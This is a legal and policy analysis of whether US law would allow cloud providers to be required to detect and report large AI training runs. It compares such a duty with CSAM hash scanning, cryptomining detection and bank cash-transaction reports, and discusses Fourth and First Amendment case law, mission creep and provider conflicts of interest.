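In *Reddick*, a detective opened files that Microsoft's software had matched in a user's cloud storage. The Fifth Circuit held that he had only confirmed what the match already showed. *Miller* reached the same result, relying on a finding that Google's hash matching was highly reliable.

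The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Wilson*. Google had reported four email attachments that none of its employees had viewed, and included a general classification of the images. A federal agent opened the attachments, learned exactly what they showed, and used those details to apply for search warrants. The court decided that he had learned something new and had viewed files that no Google employee had.

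In *Maher*, Google reported a single image, and no one there had looked at Maher's copy first, according to the opinion as quoted in Techdirt's *2nd Circuit Appeals Court Says Gmail Terms Of Service Don’t Negate 4th* (2024). The Second Circuit held that the private search doctrine did not justify opening the file without a warrant.

Two rulings from 2026 set out the disagreement most fully. In *United States of America v. Nico Aaron Lowers*, Judge Thacker (2026) compared a digital file to a sealed envelope. Google had reported 156 files from Lowers's account after viewing 31 of them, and a detective opened at least three of the others. Thacker also criticized the evidence. Prosecutors had given up the chance of a hearing and submitted nothing about the accuracy of Google's software. Google itself said the software could match "very similar" images as well as exact copies.

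Judge Newsom (2026), in *United States v. Brillhart*, rejected the comparison with an envelope or a film label. A person writes a label to describe a film, whereas software calculates a hash from the picture's own data. Newsom reasoned that if the hashes are identical, the files are too, so an officer who opens the second file will learn nothing important. The court in *Brillhart* had uncontested testimony that the hashes were reliable, which the court in *Lowers* lacked. But this difference doesn't fully explain the split, because Thacker would require a warrant for a sealed container no matter how strong the suspicion was.

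Three weeks after *Brillhart*, the D.C. Circuit declined to choose a side. In *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson*, Judge Pan (2026) noted that Google's video tool also flags altered copies and clips mixed with innocent footage, and knew of no court that had applied the private search doctrine to an inexact match. *Reddick* is arguably an exception, since PhotoDNA is designed to find near matches, but the Fifth Circuit treated the files as identical.

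Johnson's case shows how confusing the law has become for the police. A detective opened a few of the files and then, on a prosecutor's advice, asked a judge for a warrant to view them. The judge refused because he thought no warrant was necessary. The D.C. Circuit upheld the conviction partly because the detective had relied on that advice in good faith.

The good-faith exception also saved the conviction in *Maher*. In *Lowers*, the court declined to exclude the evidence because its connection to the illegal search was too remote. But the government can't count on these exceptions. A federal judge in Wisconsin held that investigators had violated Peter Braun's rights by opening unviewed files and that good faith did not excuse them, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025). An AI developer would more likely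 sue to block a monitoring law than wait for a prosecution, and the good-faith exception would not help the government defend the law itself.

A software alert about training is much weaker evidence than a hash match, because nobody has previously inspected an identical run. Newsom left open whether a search with no human involvement could qualify, and relied on the near impossibility of a mistaken match. Rahman and Tajdari tested a telemetry classifier that wrongly labeled about 3% of other activity as training. If a provider sent such an alert to the government, officials would probably need a warrant to examine the customer's code, even in circuits that let them open hash-matched files without one. The private search doctrine matters less for a billing report, since the provider has already examined the figures it sends.

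### Are usage records private?

A provider can search on the government's orders without violating the Fourth Amendment if the customer has no reasonable expectation of privacy in the information searched. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally have no such expectation for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records in 1976 and to dialed telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In *Smith*, the Court distinguished the numbers, which the phone company recorded for its own business, from what people said on the call.

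Lu applies the same distinction to cloud computing. Courts already treat IP addresses and the names of an email's sender and recipient much like dialed numbers. Lu expects courts to do the same with records of how much computing a customer bought and used, while continuing to protect the customer's encrypted content.

The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The government had obtained records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that accessing seven days of these records was a search, even though the phone company had made them for its own purposes. A cloud provider's billing records are therefore not unprotected just because the provider created them.

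On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating an armed robbery at a Virginia credit union had a warrant for Google's location records of nearby phones. Six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining Okello Chatrie's records was a search, although the police received only two hours of his movements. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable.

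A five-justice majority refused to apply the third-party doctrine because location records reveal far more about a person's life than dialed numbers do. The majority also reasoned that people don't really choose to share these records, because using a phone's apps is an ordinary part of modern life.

Neither reason applies well to a developer's cloud bill. A record of 40,000 chips rented for 90 days may expose a trade secret, but it doesn't show whether anyone visited a doctor or attended a protest. The developer also deliberately tells the provider how many chips to supply. A duty to report billing totals would therefore probably survive a challenge based on *Chatrie*.

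The ruling offers more protection for content. The majority compared location records to emails, documents and photos, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them. A developer's code, training data and model weights are much closer to those documents than to a phone bill. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026) supported the government but accepted that people have Fourth Amendment rights in their online "virtual private lockers". Kerr disagreed with the majority about whether Google's location records belonged in one.

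Justice Gorsuch, who cast the sixth vote, would abandon the expectation-of-privacy test and ask whether the records were Chatrie's own "papers" or "effects". Under this approach, the provider's bills might also be treated differently from the customer's files. But Gorsuch called the third-party doctrine indefensible, so the government couldn't rely on his vote just because a customer had shared information with a business.

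Lawyers disagree about how much of the doctrine remains. TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, describes its "slow death". Fallon notes that before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. Searches can be very personal, so a court that finds no such expectation in them would be unlikely to find one in chip-hours. It is unclear whether *Kurtz* would be decided the same way today.

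Detailed telemetry is riskier for the government than billing totals. In 2001, the Supreme Court held that measuring the heat coming from a house was a search, even though the device revealed no intimate details. In 2018, the Seventh Circuit held that the city-owned utility in Naperville, Illinois, searched homes when it recorded their electricity use every 15 minutes, although it found the practice reasonable. A cloud customer could argue that second-by-second readings reveal how it designs and trains its models, although a data center isn't a home and the provider is measuring its own machines.

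*Chatrie* would make it difficult to defend such monitoring just because it is brief. If the readings are private, the government can't argue that five minutes of them is too little to count.

### Does accepting the terms waive privacy?

Providers tell customers that they may monitor their services, so the government could argue that customers have consented to a search or have no reasonable expectation of privacy. Some courts have accepted this argument. According to Lu, a federal court in California held in *United States v. Bohannon* (2020) that a OneDrive user had consented to Microsoft's scan by accepting its terms. A Minnesota appeals court reached a similar conclusion about Dropbox.

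Other courts distinguish a company's access from police access. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that people could still expect their emails to be private even though their internet provider reserved a right to access them. In *Maher*, the Second Circuit rejected the government's argument based on Google's terms of service.

In *Lowers*, Thacker compared online storage to a hotel room. Guests know that a housekeeper will come in and may report anything illegal, but they don't expect the police to enter without a warrant. Google had warned that it might analyze files for illegal content, and Thacker accepted that this reduced users' privacy without ending it. The law firm ZwillGen's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026) explains that a provider's permission to scan a customer's files does not pass to the government.

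Thacker refused to follow a 2003 Eleventh Circuit case about FedEx, whose labels told customers not to send cash and warned that it might open their packages. The Eleventh Circuit had held that nobody could expect privacy after such a warning. In *Brillhart*, the same court called the question of privacy in Google email accounts "close" and decided the case on other grounds, so it may no longer treat a warning as conclusive.

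Consent may also depend on the wording of the terms of service. A federal court in New York held in *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014) that a passing reference to law enforcement was not enough for consent, but a clear statement that the company would actively assist the police was. None of the three large cloud providers states in its terms that it will monitor customers' content for law enforcement, according to Lu, so even this approach currently gives the government little help.

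A provider could add a clause to its contracts saying it calculates the size of each customer's training runs and reports the largest ones to the government. That would be much better evidence of consent than a general right to "monitor" the service. But if a statute forced every provider to add the clause, a developer that objected could not rent chips in the US without accepting it, and a court could reasonably doubt that the developer had agreed voluntarily.

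### Three possible duties

Lu, writing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in 2025, argues that monitoring laws become more vulnerable as they demand more than providers already know. The cases suggest the following results for three versions of such a law:

| Duty | Does the provider search for the government? | Does the search reach private information? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
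| Report training runs it already knows about | Probably not | Usually not | Survives |
| Search usage records for large runs | Probably yes | Probably not for billing totals, less certain for detailed telemetry | Probably survives if limited to billing |
| Inspect code or training data | Yes | Yes | Probably fails without a warrant |

A duty to report known runs closely resembles the CSAM law that the Sixth Circuit considered in *Miller*. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would not have made providers government agents, because it covered transactions they knew about and did not order them to scan. Lu's argument is persuasive for a contract that openly mentions training a large model. It is less persuasive if "knowledge" includes what a provider should have known, because the threat of a penalty might push the provider into searching, and *Skinner* allows courts to consider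 that kind of pressure.

If a law required providers to add up every customer's chip-hours, they would be searching on the government's orders, and Lu warns that a provider could then become a government agent. Even then, the Fourth Amendment would restrict the provider only if the search intruded on something protected. If billing totals are like dialed numbers, an official could examine them without a warrant, and so could a company acting for that official.

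A duty to inspect content has no such defense. Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data or use confidential computing have taken deliberate steps to keep it private, like someone who locks a briefcase. Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption could not create a constitutional right to privacy, because it resembled writing in a foreign language. Lu answers that anyone can learn a language, but a good encryption key keeps everyone else out. *Chatrie*, which came after Lu's article, makes the dispute less important, because it suggests that private documents in the cloud can be protected whether or not their owner encrypted them.

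Foreign customers may have weaker claims. In 1990, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen from a search of his homes in Mexico. It is less clear whether a foreign company could object to a search of its data on a machine in Virginia. A law that covered only foreign customers, as the 2024 proposal did, would therefore avoid some objections that an American developer could raise.

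### Would the provider have its own reason to look?

Companies can cite their reputations as a reason to scan for CSAM, and Thacker accepted that users would leave Google if it became known as a safe place to store such material. Scanning for cryptocurrency miners protects a provider's income, but scanning for training runs could drive away valuable customers.

Lu suggests that providers could cite their acceptable use policies' bans on malicious use, but those bans don't cover a training run merely because it is large. Lu also points out that a monitoring program created in response to a new law would be hard to present as a private business decision.

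Providers collect billing records and power readings for their own purposes, and they may also want to know what a large customer is doing so they can plan how many chips to buy. A court could find that those purposes explain the data collection but not a separate program that looks for training and reports it to the government. According to Lu, a company can be a government agent even if it has some private or economic purpose.

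*Bebris* suggests that judges may not look very closely at a company's stated reason for a search it chose to conduct. If a statute requires the search, that reason may not help at all. The lack of a business motive is therefore most damaging to a nominally voluntary program, where the government would have to show that providers were not acting on its behalf.

### Could a required search still be reasonable?

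The Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches. In *Skinner*, railroad workers persuaded the Supreme Court that drug and alcohol tests were searches, but they still lost. The Court held that the government could require the tests without a warrant because it had a special need to prevent train accidents, beyond the ordinary aim of catching criminals.

A government could defend AI monitoring as a safety measure. Its argument would be stronger if the results went to a technical agency rather than to prosecutors. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected a hospital program that tested pregnant patients for cocaine, because its immediate purpose was to produce evidence for the police. Reading a developer's source code would be much harder to justify if billing records could provide most of what the agency needed.

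Providers have Fourth Amendment rights in their own business records too. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. In 2019, a federal judge blocked a New York City law that required Airbnb and similar companies to hand over data about nearly all their listings every month.

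These cases suggest that even a law limited to usage records could be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. A requirement to send the government every customer's chip-hours each month would resemble the New York law. A requirement to report only the few customers above a high threshold would be easier to defend, especially if the provider could challenge a demand before complying.

### Reporting facts and judging danger

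A provider could also object that a reporting law compels it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts normally uphold laws that compel speech only if they are narrowly designed to serve a compelling government interest. They apply a more lenient test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), to required commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

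Lu expects a report of a customer's name, payment details and computing use to pass the easier test. Providers already collect this information, and national security is a substantial reason to ask for it. An estimate of the operations used is slightly easier to dispute, since two careful providers could assume different utilization levels. Lawmakers could avoid that problem by asking for the type and number of chips rented and the hours, and leaving the calculation to the government.

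Lu argues that a test based on a model's capabilities, like the one in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, could make providers give an opinion about whether a model is dangerous instead of reporting a fact. Courts have been wary of similar requirements. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit held that California could not make companies warn that the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer, because there was no strong scientific consensus that it does. Experts often disagree at least as much about the risks of an AI model that is still being trained.

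In 2024, the same court found that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The companies had to send those reports to the state's attorney general, so a cloud provider might have a First Amendment claim even if the government kept the provider's assessment of a model confidential. A law could avoid this problem by requiring the provider to report only facts and having government experts judge the danger.

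Lu's final First Amendment argument is that if customers hold the encryption keys, a provider might have to write new software to get at their data, which would be compelled speech. Some courts have treated encryption code as expression, at least when academics publish it to share ideas. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question.

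This argument is weaker than Lu's Fourth Amendment one. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that makes a machine work, and a tool for unlocking customers' data looks more like the second kind. Lu replies that Amazon, Microsoft and Google publicly promote privacy, so the government would be forcing them to contradict their own message. A judge might accept that, but could also see the order as regulating what the companies' products do. A law limited to billing records would avoid the objection, because providers can total chip-hours without decrypting anything.

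## Does existing scanning justify looking for training runs, or is that different in kind?

A search for training runs would use much the same methods that cloud providers already use to catch cryptocurrency miners. But it would flag lawful work because of its scale and report it to a government, whereas existing scans look for violations of the law or the provider's rules. Existing scanning is therefore a good precedent for examining usage records but a weak one for reporting the results. US banking law is a closer precedent for a reporting duty, since it requires banks to report large cash transactions whether or not anything seems wrong.

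### The activities side by side

| | Mining | Malware | Known CSAM | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it unlawful or banned by contract? | Usually lawful, but contracts ban it or require approval | Using it against others is a crime, and contracts ban it | Possessing it is a serious crime, and contracts ban it | Lawful, and standard contracts set no limit on size |
| Is there a known example to match? | Yes, known programs and calculations | Yes, known files and code patterns | Yes, confirmed images | No, each run is new |
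| What does the provider read? | Telemetry and account activity, or memory if the customer buys scanning | Disk files and memory, if the customer buys scanning | The images themselves | Billing records and telemetry |
| Who is harmed? | Whoever pays the bill, often the provider | The customer and anyone its machines can reach | The child in the picture | Nobody directly, though the finished model might harm the public |
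| What does a flag prove? | That mining is probably going on, but not who started it | That a malicious file is probably there, but not who put it there | That a listed picture is probably there | That a customer used a lot of computing power, probably for training |
| What follows? | An alert, and perhaps throttling or suspension | The customer cleans up | A report to NCMEC, and often the loss of the account | Under most proposals, a report to a government |

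Providers would detect training runs in much the same way as they detect cryptocurrency mining, but would then report them to an outside body. Of the three existing practices, only CSAM scanning regularly leads to such a report. Supporters of provider oversight therefore have to cite mining detection as the precedent for the method and CSAM scanning as the precedent for reporting. Each has a justification that doesn't apply to training, since miners break their contracts and often don't pay, and possessing CSAM is a serious crime.

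### The case for continuity

Providers would need to collect little new data to look for training runs. Heim and colleagues found that providers already use their records for billing, marketing, maintenance and fraud detection. They also pass some records to other companies, for instance to assess credit risk or promote services. In interviews, commercial providers said that they often study how customers' chips behave and how their machines communicate, to run the service more efficiently. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research based on such data. Since providers already study usage for their own purposes, customers shouldn't be very surprised if a provider notices that they are training a model.

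Reading these records also intrudes much less than scanning that many people are already subject to. A photo service computes a fingerprint of every picture a family uploads. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) describes what a data center operator can learn from the number and type of chips, the hours of use and the amount of internet traffic. None of this reveals what a model is learning. If a company may scan private photos, it seems odd to object to it adding up a corporation's chip-hours.

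CSAM matching has to cover every customer because any of them might upload an illegal picture, but very few customers can train a frontier model. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* cited an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4 and predicted that a threshold at that level would catch only a handful of models at first. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost more, with the 83 million H100 hours coming to $166 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. For a customer with that budget, filling in a form is a small burden. Such a customer is also a company, and Heim and colleagues note that privacy laws such as the EU's protect individuals much more than they protect corporations.

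Cryptocurrency mining detection is the closest parallel, because Google's abuse monitoring already infers what kind of job a customer is running from how the hardware behaves. The consequences can be worse than a report, since Google may suspend the customer's whole project. Microsoft also relied on its own business records when it cut off services to Israel's Ministry of Defense in 2025. Asking a customer with 40,000 chips what it is training seems modest compared with these actions.

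### Where the comparison breaks down

Existing scanning looks for abuse, but large-scale training is lawful, and a developer that rents 40,000 AI chips for it is using them as the provider hoped. The best reply to this objection is that cryptocurrency mining is lawful too, yet providers chose to ban it, and they could just as easily require customers to declare large training runs. This argument works well for a provider acting by its own choice, but much less well for a government, because providers banned mining to protect their own income and capacity. If they added a clause about training only because officials wanted reports, the clause would in effect be a regulation, and officials would have to justify it as one.

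A training flag also proves less than the other flags do. When a provider correctly matches CSAM, it has found illegal material, but when it correctly flags a training run, it has found only a large customer and can't tell from the flag whether the model is dangerous or the developer careless.

But a flag doesn't have to prove wrongdoing if nobody treats it as an accusation. Where the law already requires developers to declare large runs, the provider's figure can confirm the declaration, and a large run without one would be evidence of a violation. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a customer has broken a rule. This answers most of the objection, provided that legislators regulate developers first. A classifier's mistakes would also matter less, because a false alarm would lead to a question about a missing declaration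 rather than a police investigation.

The next objection is that a search for training runs would not serve the customer. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and 12 other security researchers, 2021) distinguishes antivirus software, which protects the user, from scanning that works against the user. The paper is about phones and personal computers, and was partly a response to Apple's plan, since dropped, to check iPhone photos for CSAM, but the distinction also applies to the cloud. Google's memory scanner protects the business that buys it, whereas a search for training runs would do nothing for the customer and very little for the provider, which earns money from the run.

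Supporters can reply that providers have some reasons to look for training runs, such as planning how many chips to buy and complying with export controls. But planning requires only a forecast of demand, and the government imposes export controls, so a court might not accept either as an independent purpose for the search. A provider that gains nothing from finding a training run may also not search thoroughly.

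The last objection is that reports could expose trade secrets. A report listing the customer, the number of chips and the starting date would help a competitor guess when a new model was coming and how much its developer was spending on it. A series of reports might show that the developer had found a cheaper way to train. Providers don't routinely send governments this kind of information about law-abiding businesses as part of their existing scanning. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield support oversight of computing power but concede that giving more people access to sensitive commercial information makes leaks more likely.

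The government could ask for very little, perhaps only the customer's name and the fact that it had passed the threshold. Heim and colleagues propose something similar, with general usage data available to regulators on request and detailed records kept confidential unless they are needed for an investigation. That would reduce the damage from a leak. But they also suggest catching customers that split one run among several providers, which would require the providers to share information. This could increase the damage, since Google might learn about a rival's run on Microsoft's machines. Heim and colleagues want a technical system that would protect such secrets, and Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict the sharing.

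Scanning for CSAM and cryptomining is a poor precedent for a legal duty to detect training runs, even if the technical work is similar. Those scans look for violations that providers have their own reasons to find, while training is lawful and gives them no such reason. Careful drafting can limit what a flag implies and what a report reveals, but it can't remove those two differences.

### Bank reports of large cash transactions

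US banks must report some lawful conduct. When a customer deposits, withdraws or exchanges more than $10,000 in cash, the bank must file a currency transaction report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury Department. The report identifies the person who carried out the transaction and anyone they were acting for. The bank must file even if it suspects no wrongdoing, such as when a restaurant owner deposits $12,000 in cash after a busy weekend. The rule doesn't cover checks or electronic transfers, and banks can exempt some established customers that regularly handle a lot of cash.

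Banks also file suspicious-activity reports, which depend on judgment. An employee might notice that a transaction makes no sense or is unusual for that customer, and refer it to a colleague who decides whether to report it.

| | Large cash report | Suspicious-activity report |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | More than $10,000 in cash | Signs that something may be wrong |
| How much judgment does it need? | Very little | A lot |
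| What does it imply about the customer? | Nothing | A possible crime |
| What would be the equivalent for AI training? | A customer passes a set number of chip-hours | A customer's usage contradicts its declaration |

Egan and Heim modeled their 2023 proposal on banking, but it mixes reporting based on size with reporting based on suspicion. Providers would check the identity of customers above a threshold, then report those that fit a "high-risk" profile. Suggested signs of high risk include unclear funding and a request for much more computing power than today's leading models need. The second sign would put an ambitious but honest developer in the same category as a company with hidden owners. A report based on size alone would be fairer, because it would apply to everyone above a published threshold and wouldn't suggest wrongdoing.

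### Why the Supreme Court upheld the cash reports

The legal basis for the cash reports is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress passed to help investigators trace money from crime and tax evasion. Banks, some of their customers and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged it. A lower court found that the domestic reporting rules violated the Fourth Amendment and blocked them, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974).

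Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, first considered the banks' own rights. He reasoned that businesses have no unlimited right to keep their affairs secret, and that the Court had previously allowed the government to demand reports from them. He added that a bank is "not a mere stranger or bystander" to a cash deposit, because it takes part in the transaction, earns money from such business and already has much of the information.

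Rehnquist acknowledged that banks would sometimes have to ask customers for details only because the government wanted them. He accepted this because the demand was limited and specific, and because Congress had reason to think criminals misused large cash transactions. The Court found it even easier to uphold a separate rule about carrying money across the border, since Congress has broad power over foreign commerce.

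Much of this reasoning fits cloud providers. A provider is a party to the rental, profits from it and already knows the number of chips and hours. A duty to report those figures would be at least as specific as the duty to report cash transactions. If it covered only foreign customers, it could also rest on Congress's power over foreign commerce. *Shultz* is therefore a better precedent for a reporting duty than the CSAM cases, in which companies had chosen to search.

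The ruling was narrower than its result suggests, however, because the Court rejected the banks' claims against the domestic reports but did not decide the customers' claims. None of the customers who sued had said that they made cash transactions above $10,000, so the Court held that they lacked standing. The Court's 1976 ruling on bank records answered much of the remaining question, but its answer is less clear for data as detailed as telemetry.

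Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, agreed with the majority only because the Treasury's rules were so limited. Without their two votes there would have been no majority. Powell wrote that a "significant extension" of the reporting would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial transactions can reveal a person's activities and beliefs. A developer's chip-hours reveal nothing so personal, but Powell also worried that officials could get the reports without going to a judge, and a reporting duty for cloud providers would allow that too.

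The factual basis would also be weaker. Congress had heard extensive testimony about criminals who used cash and secret bank accounts. The case for watching frontier training rests mostly on what future models might do, and there is no comparable record of customers secretly training dangerous models on rented chips. Cash is also hard to trace by other means, whereas a well-known developer usually announces its models.

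### What the cash reports cost

Banks and other businesses now file roughly 20 million currency transaction reports a year. The best-known cost estimates cover much more than these reports. Egan and Heim cite a software vendor's figure of $40.7 billion for all financial-crime compliance by US institutions in 2022. The only cost figure in the *Shultz* record doesn't include the cash reports. It is the $392,000, about 0.2% of annual profit, that Bank of America spent in 1971 on copying checks and other records.

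A rule for frontier training would produce far fewer reports, perhaps a few dozen a year, so the paperwork would cost little. But the government would need specialists to interpret the reports and would have to enforce the rule. Regulators barely enforced the cash-reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and many banks didn't comply. Reporting rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Cloud providers would have even less reason of their own to report customers than the banks did.

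Customers also responded to enforcement by staying below the threshold. Someone with $27,000 in cash could make three deposits of $9,000, a practice called structuring, which Congress has since made a crime. An AI developer could similarly divide a training run among several providers. Heim and colleagues thought this would be difficult because they expected each new generation of models to need about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the threshold were set just above the current models, a developer would need more than ten large providers to keep every part below it. That argument is much weaker now, because many frontier models released in 2026 didn't reach 10²⁶ operations.

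The $10,000 figure also illustrates a risk of fixed thresholds. It has not changed since the early 1970s, when it was worth roughly $80,000 in today's money, so inflation has steadily brought more transactions under the rule without any decision by Congress. Cheaper chips would similarly push more training runs over a fixed threshold measured in operations.

### Would the search spread to new targets?

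Many critics of scanning worry more about its later targets than its first one. Abelson and colleagues wrote, "Once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them." They expected courts to make companies use scanners on people's devices to block intimate pictures shared without consent, and copyright owners to then sue to have infringing copies blocked in the same way.

Those predictions also describe a real case. In 2009, the Chinese government ordered computer makers to supply a program called Green Dam with every PC sold in the country. Officials presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. A flaw in the program let any website a user visited take control of the computer. The government later backed away from making it compulsory.

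Green Dam shows that a scanner may have purposes beyond the advertised one. It is weaker evidence that scanning expands gradually, because the political search terms were there from the start and an authoritarian government was in charge.

US banking law is a better example of expansion. The Bank Secrecy Act began with record-keeping and reports of large transactions. Banks now also have to verify customers and their owners, assess risks, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity, and the law's aims have grown to include stopping terrorist financing. Even in the 1970s, the Treasury could share cash reports with any federal department that asked in writing and explained why it needed them. Cloud regulation has already expanded in the same way. The 2021 order to identify foreign customers was a response to hacking, and within three years it had become part of a proposal to require reports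 of AI training.

Carnegie Endowment's *Content Moderation* describes how regulators and the public increasingly turn to cloud providers when the providers' customers won't remove harmful material. Its main example is Amazon's suspension in January 2021 of Parler, a social network popular with far-right groups. Amazon didn't need to scan Parler's private files, so the case is about the power to cut customers off. That power would make a list of large AI developers more tempting to use, because a government that disliked one of them would know which provider to pressure.

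But some rules have stayed narrow or shrunk. The Treasury first told banks to copy every check, then exempted checks of $100 or less, which were about 90% of personal checks. When EU governments debated access to encrypted messages in 2020, they discussed terrorism and organized crime as well as child abuse, but the EU's exemption for scanning messages still covers only child sexual abuse. The Commerce Department never finished its rule on AI training. In these examples from democracies, expansion mostly required a new law, order or regulation, which opponents had some chance to fight.

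Supporters of compute oversight have already suggested uses beyond checking the size of training runs. Heim and colleagues mention measuring data centers' environmental impact, checking what kind of data a developer used, and refusing to run unlicensed models. Billing records and power readings would be enough to measure environmental impact, but not to check training data. A provider that began by counting chip-hours could therefore face pressure to inspect the material it now promises not to read.

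Monitoring based on usage records is easier to check for misuse than monitoring based on hash lists. Outsiders can't tell whether someone has added a political photograph to a list of CSAM hashes, because it would be illegal to publish the images behind it. A government can publish a training threshold and the formula for calculating it, and a developer can check its own total. A program that only adds up chip-hours also can't search for a banned slogan. An engineer could retrain a telemetry classifier to recognize other kinds of work, though, and the provider might keep its details secret to prevent evasion.

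Abelson and colleagues recommend building such limits into the technology, and give the example of speed cameras that detect only speeding cars at a single location. They also argue that a private space deserves the same protection wherever the data is stored. By that standard, a rented cluster containing unreleased code is a private space, but the provider's own bill for it is not.

Legal limits also matter, because a threshold is easy to change. During the *Shultz* case, a lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the Treasury secretary could change the $10,000 threshold, or even the definition of a transaction, at any time. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield would exclude small-scale computing from oversight and restrict what regulators may ask for. They also want public consultation on new rules, court review, and published reports on how officials use their powers. A law could go further and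 require a vote in Congress before regulators could lower the threshold or demand more kinds of records.

American safeguards wouldn't bind other governments. The Carnegie Endowment warns that when democracies make excessive demands on cloud providers, they help authoritarian governments justify their own. If Washington required reports on foreign developers, China could demand reports on American developers that use data centers on its territory. Heim and colleagues expect that states would have strong incentives to misuse such access to gather intelligence. They note that China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to help the state, and that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts.

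### When the provider is a rival or an investor

Cloud providers often have a commercial interest in their customers' frontier training, whereas a bank usually has no stake in what a customer does with $12,000 in cash. Some providers train models that compete with their customers' models, and some own part of a customer. Google does both, since it develops Gemini and has invested in Anthropic, a Google Cloud customer.

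A cloud provider that profits from a customer's success has a reason to help it avoid attention. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024, though it was examining competition rather than false reporting.

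A provider could collude with a customer without telling an obvious lie. Suppose a customer uses 45,000 H100s for 90 days. If the provider assumes that the chips averaged 34% of their rated speed, the total is about 1.17 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold in Biden's order. If it assumes 25%, the total is about 8.7 × 10²⁵, and the provider has nothing to report. Both assumptions are plausible, and a provider that owned shares in the customer would have a reason to choose the lower one.

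A provider that competes with its customer is instead tempted to report a borderline run that it would have ignored from a customer it didn't compete with, or to slow the customer's work while it investigates. It could also learn from the records. Amazon has promised not to use such records to compete with its customers, but a reporting program would require some of its employees to study them. A separate compliance team could reduce the risk, as long as its findings didn't reach the people who plan Amazon's own models.

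Existing scanning creates few conflicts of interest. Amazon, Microsoft and Google gain nothing by hiding a customer's CSAM, and they want to get rid of miners who don't pay, so their record is a poor guide to how honestly they would report a partner's or rival's training run.

Heim and colleagues propose outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licenses for providers. They would also consider limiting the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude. Banking offers some support for protecting whistleblowers, since in 2022 Congress increased the rewards for people who report money-laundering violations.

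Having the government calculate the number of operations would help here too, because nobody with a financial interest would choose the assumptions. Officials could also compare the chips that providers report with a registry of chip sales, another idea that Heim and colleagues support. A provider that owned 100,000 chips but accounted for only 50,000 would have to explain how the rest were being used.

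None of this creates an independent check when a company trains a model on its own machines. Heim and colleagues compare this to a corporation that runs its own bank, and suggest that regulators may have to inspect the data center themselves. The provider's abuse scanning would not be a precedent for such inspections, because the government would be monitoring the provider.
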